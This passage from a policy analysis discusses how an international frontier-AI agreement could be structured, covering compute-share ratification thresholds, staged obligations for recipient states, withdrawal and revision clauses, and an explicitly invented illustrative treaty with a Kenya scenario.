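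A provider could therefore keep its leverage for years by offering continued access to new models and large amounts of rented compute. A one-off delivery of chips is much riskier. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a country that received 50,000 chips today could use them in two years to do what would now take 450,000. By then the chips would be more dangerous, and the supplier would have lost most of its control over them.

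## How could a package be built so that one part cannot block the rest?

Governments could make a recipient's access to compute depend on its safety rules without making the United States and China wait for a worldwide deal on compute. They would have to write several agreements instead of one, and choose carefully which agreements depend on others.

### Agreements that can start alone

Scher and colleagues note that governments used separate treaties to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, stop nuclear weapons from spreading and cut the superpowers' arsenals. They expect that governments would also split the draft agreement in their paper into separate treaties. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) consider a framework convention on AI, in which states first accept loosely worded duties and later add protocols that spell them out.

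Leaving the details for later is risky when a technology moves fast. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, contained no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Lennart Finke argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI develops too quickly to leave binding limits for a later agreement. Finke would impose limits at once and let the parties work out afterwards when to lift them.

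A separate protocol protects the rest of an agreement only if the rest can take effect without it. The whole Pandemic Agreement, for example, is held up until its annex is agreed. AI negotiators could avoid this by making compute access depend on the safety rules, but not the reverse. A recipient that refused the safety rules would get no compute, but a dispute over compute couldn't stop the rules from taking effect among the frontier states.

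Such a package mostly disadvantages recipients, because they lose the power to hold up the safety agreement, which may be their best way to get a generous offer.

### Counting compute instead of countries

Treaties often take effect after a set number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five, including three from Council members, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A frontier safety agreement with that rule could come into force even if neither the United States nor China had ratified it.

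Negotiators could instead require that members together hold a certain share of the world's AI compute. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about 75 percent, China about 15 percent, and everyone else about 10 percent, so the threshold would determine who has a veto.

| Share required | Can the US block it? | Can China block it alone? | Can other countries block it without either? |
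|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | No | No |
| 80% | Yes | No | No |
| 88% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes, if those that refuse hold more than 5% |

The United States and its partners could reach an 80 percent threshold without China. An 88 percent threshold would require both frontier states to join, and nobody else could block them.

The estimates could easily be wrong by a few percentage points, enough to change who has a veto. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts as American or Emirati. Other countries could gain a veto during ratification just by building data centres, so the treaty should use figures from a fixed date. Naming the United States and China would be simpler, though it would be awkward if a third country later caught up.

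A compute threshold also doesn't account for supplier countries. The Netherlands may own few AI chips, but an agreement would need its help to control ASML's exports. The treaty could require particular suppliers to ratify it as well, but this would give each of them a veto.

### Benefits in stages, duties by capacity

The customs agreement of 2013 let poor countries postpone obligations until they had help meeting them. An AI agreement could do the same for obligations that take trained staff, such as licensing data centres and checking chip shipments. A ban on very large training runs can start at once, because complying costs nothing for a country that couldn't afford such a run.

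A company might move its chips to the country with the slowest schedule. To prevent this, the benefits could follow the same schedule as the duties. A government could take as long as it needed to train inspectors, but it would get no large cluster until they were at work. This is safer, but the countries with the fewest trained staff would wait longest for compute.

### Leaving and changing the rules

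Finke reviewed the exit terms of eight treaties or treaty families, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. The terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim, and none set out conditions for ending the treaty altogether.

Finke recommends that an agreement limiting AI training let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

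Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves. They would require it to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that had decided to race would need those chips, so it might well ignore the requirement. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

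The agreement also needs a way to relax its limits. Under Finke's plan, a new organization would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that wanted to resume training could therefore reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a subset of members decide if unanimity looks too unlikely. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and changing its main terms takes consensus on the Executive Council, so a state on the council that wanted to keep the limits could block any attempt to relax them.

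Thresholds need more frequent review than that. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a limit left unchanged for three years would allow models that would take 27 times as much computation to train today. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals for reviews every year or even every couple of months. Scher and colleagues would hold conferences every three years but let a technical body adjust definitions in between, subject to a council veto. Limits built into chips could also adapt to new problems without a new treaty, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The political drawback of faster revision is that a government could be bound by rules its parliament never approved.

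### An illustrative agreement

The agreement below is only an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its thresholds and sums of money are invented.

| Part | Members | When it takes effect | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety core | US, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, with a parallel promise from Taiwan | When all the named states, holding at least 88% of AI compute, have ratified | Caps training runs, admits inspectors, requires incident reports and controls chip exports |
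| Access protocol | Any state | When one provider and five recipients have ratified | Offers hosted models and rented compute in stages to states that adopt matching rules |
| Development fund | Any state | When donors have pledged $1 billion | Pays for training, electricity and public services, but not advanced chips, and sets no safety conditions |

The United States and China would probably have to begin with an interim deal smaller than the safety core. *The Scramble* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, and predicts that a crisis over superintelligence would leave far less time. In its scenario, the two governments would work frantically for two to four weeks on an interim deal to gain about three months. They would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors while engineers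 built better tools. Other countries would join in the next phase.

Several 2026 proposals could supply parts of that interim deal. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. IFP, a US think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare for verification, while other countries' AI institutes do related work. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September is a start, but it does not include inspections.

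Suppose the core takes effect and Kenya joins the access protocol. In its first year, Kenya bans training runs above the cap and registers its large clusters. In return, it gets hosted models at low prices. Once the fund has paid to train Kenya's inspectors, Kenya starts licensing data centres and can rent compute to run models of its choice. When it admits international inspectors, it can also rent compute to train models below the cap.

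If donors pledge only $300 million, the fund never starts. The core continues, and Kenya keeps its hosted models. But Kenya can't train enough inspectors, so its later duties and its rented compute are delayed. The frontier states lose some help against chip smuggling, while Kenya loses much of what it joined for and can't block the core in protest. *Treaty-Following AI* lists continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises among the hurdles for agreements on advanced AI, and separating the fund from the core makes that enforcement harder.

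A levy would be more dependable than pledges. If the suppliers exported $200 billion of AI chips a year, a 0.5 percent charge would raise $1 billion. But their legislatures would have to approve the levy, and if the core had to wait for that approval, the fund could again block the core. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that the UN secretary-general has reported on ways to finance AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries, but these are also voluntary.

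If China stays out, the remaining countries hold at most 85 percent of compute and the core doesn't take effect, but the fund and the access protocol can still start. Recipients would then owe only reporting and security duties, since it would be unfair to hold Kenya to a cap that the frontier states had not accepted. Negotiators could let lighter duties, such as model testing and incident reports, begin at 70 percent of compute, which the United States could meet by itself. Without a cap, though, the agreement would have failed at its most important task.

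If the United States stays out, the others hold only about 25 percent, so even the lighter duties don't begin. On the forum LessWrong, eva b has outlined an agreement for that situation, in which middle powers would jointly deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They would have to pressure countries far stronger than themselves, which is much harder than withholding compute from a recipient.

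Finally, suppose Kenya secretly uses rented compute for a prohibited training run. The provider can suspend access immediately while the core and the fund continue. If access is worth 5 units a year to Kenya and cheating could gain it 3 units before anyone noticed, losing one year's access would outweigh the gain.

Someone still has to decide whether Kenya cheated or was just late. Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which their council could order more monitoring or call for sanctions. In the illustration, a provider could suspend access for 30 days, but access would then resume unless a panel that included recipient states confirmed the breach. That would make it harder for a provider to invent a violation during a trade dispute.

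None of this would deter a frontier state, because it owns its chips. The main deterrent to China breaking the cap would be the risk that the United States would stop observing it too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its promises. The core would depend far more on that confidence than on the access protocol.

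### How the designs compare

| | Single undertaking | Illustrative agreement | Fully separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slowest, since everything waits for the last dispute | Fast if the US and China agree | Fast for easy subjects |
| Coverage | Widest if it succeeds, none if it fails | Few states at first, more as access attracts them | Wide for light duties, probably narrow for costly ones |
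| Fairness | Recipients bargain over everything | Recipients get benefits but have little say over the core | No conditions on aid, but no assurance that any arrives |
| Resistance to holdouts | Weak | Strong against recipients, weak against frontier states and named suppliers | Strong on paper, though states can still link the tracks informally |

The worst feature of a single undertaking is that a dispute about money could delay urgent safety rules for years. Suppose the safety core has a 25 percent chance of passing alone, the access protocol 80 percent and the fund 60 percent, and these chances are independent. All three would then pass together 12 percent of the time. If the other odds stayed the same, bundling would help the safety core only if it raised the frontier states' chance of accepting the core from 25 percent to more than 52 percent. Offering compute to third countries seems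 unlikely to do that.

If safety and benefits are on fully separate tracks, a recipient that gets its benefits anyway has little reason to pay for inspectors or police chip shipments, and a frontier state that has its safety agreement has little reason to finish the talks on benefits. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* recommends drawing on the climate deal's mix of voluntary commitments, regular updates and mutual pressure. That mix could attract many countries but does little to make a government accept a burdensome limit.

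Critics of the illustrative agreement could say that a few powerful states would write the safety rules and everyone else could only accept them. In Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, ordinary members may recommend amendments, but the US–China council doesn't have to adopt them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes like-minded groups that write rules among themselves and accept a smaller membership to stay cohesive. It classes China's organization as open to all, so states that disliked the core could join that organization instead.

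Inviting a few more countries to help draft an agreement may not be enough. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, but by July 2025 neither they nor any other Global Majority country had signed it, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). The convention had been open for signature for less than a year, so some may just have been slow to sign.

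ICT4Peace (2026) recommends a funded seat for developing countries in global governance talks, which would at least let them send experts. The illustrative agreement could go further and give recipients half the votes on the access rules, much as developing countries have half the seats on the committee that runs the ozone fund. It could also guarantee recipients a hearing whenever the core's members reviewed the cap. Giving recipients a binding vote on the cap would answer the objection better, but if changes required consensus, any recipient could hold up a safety decision until it got more compute.
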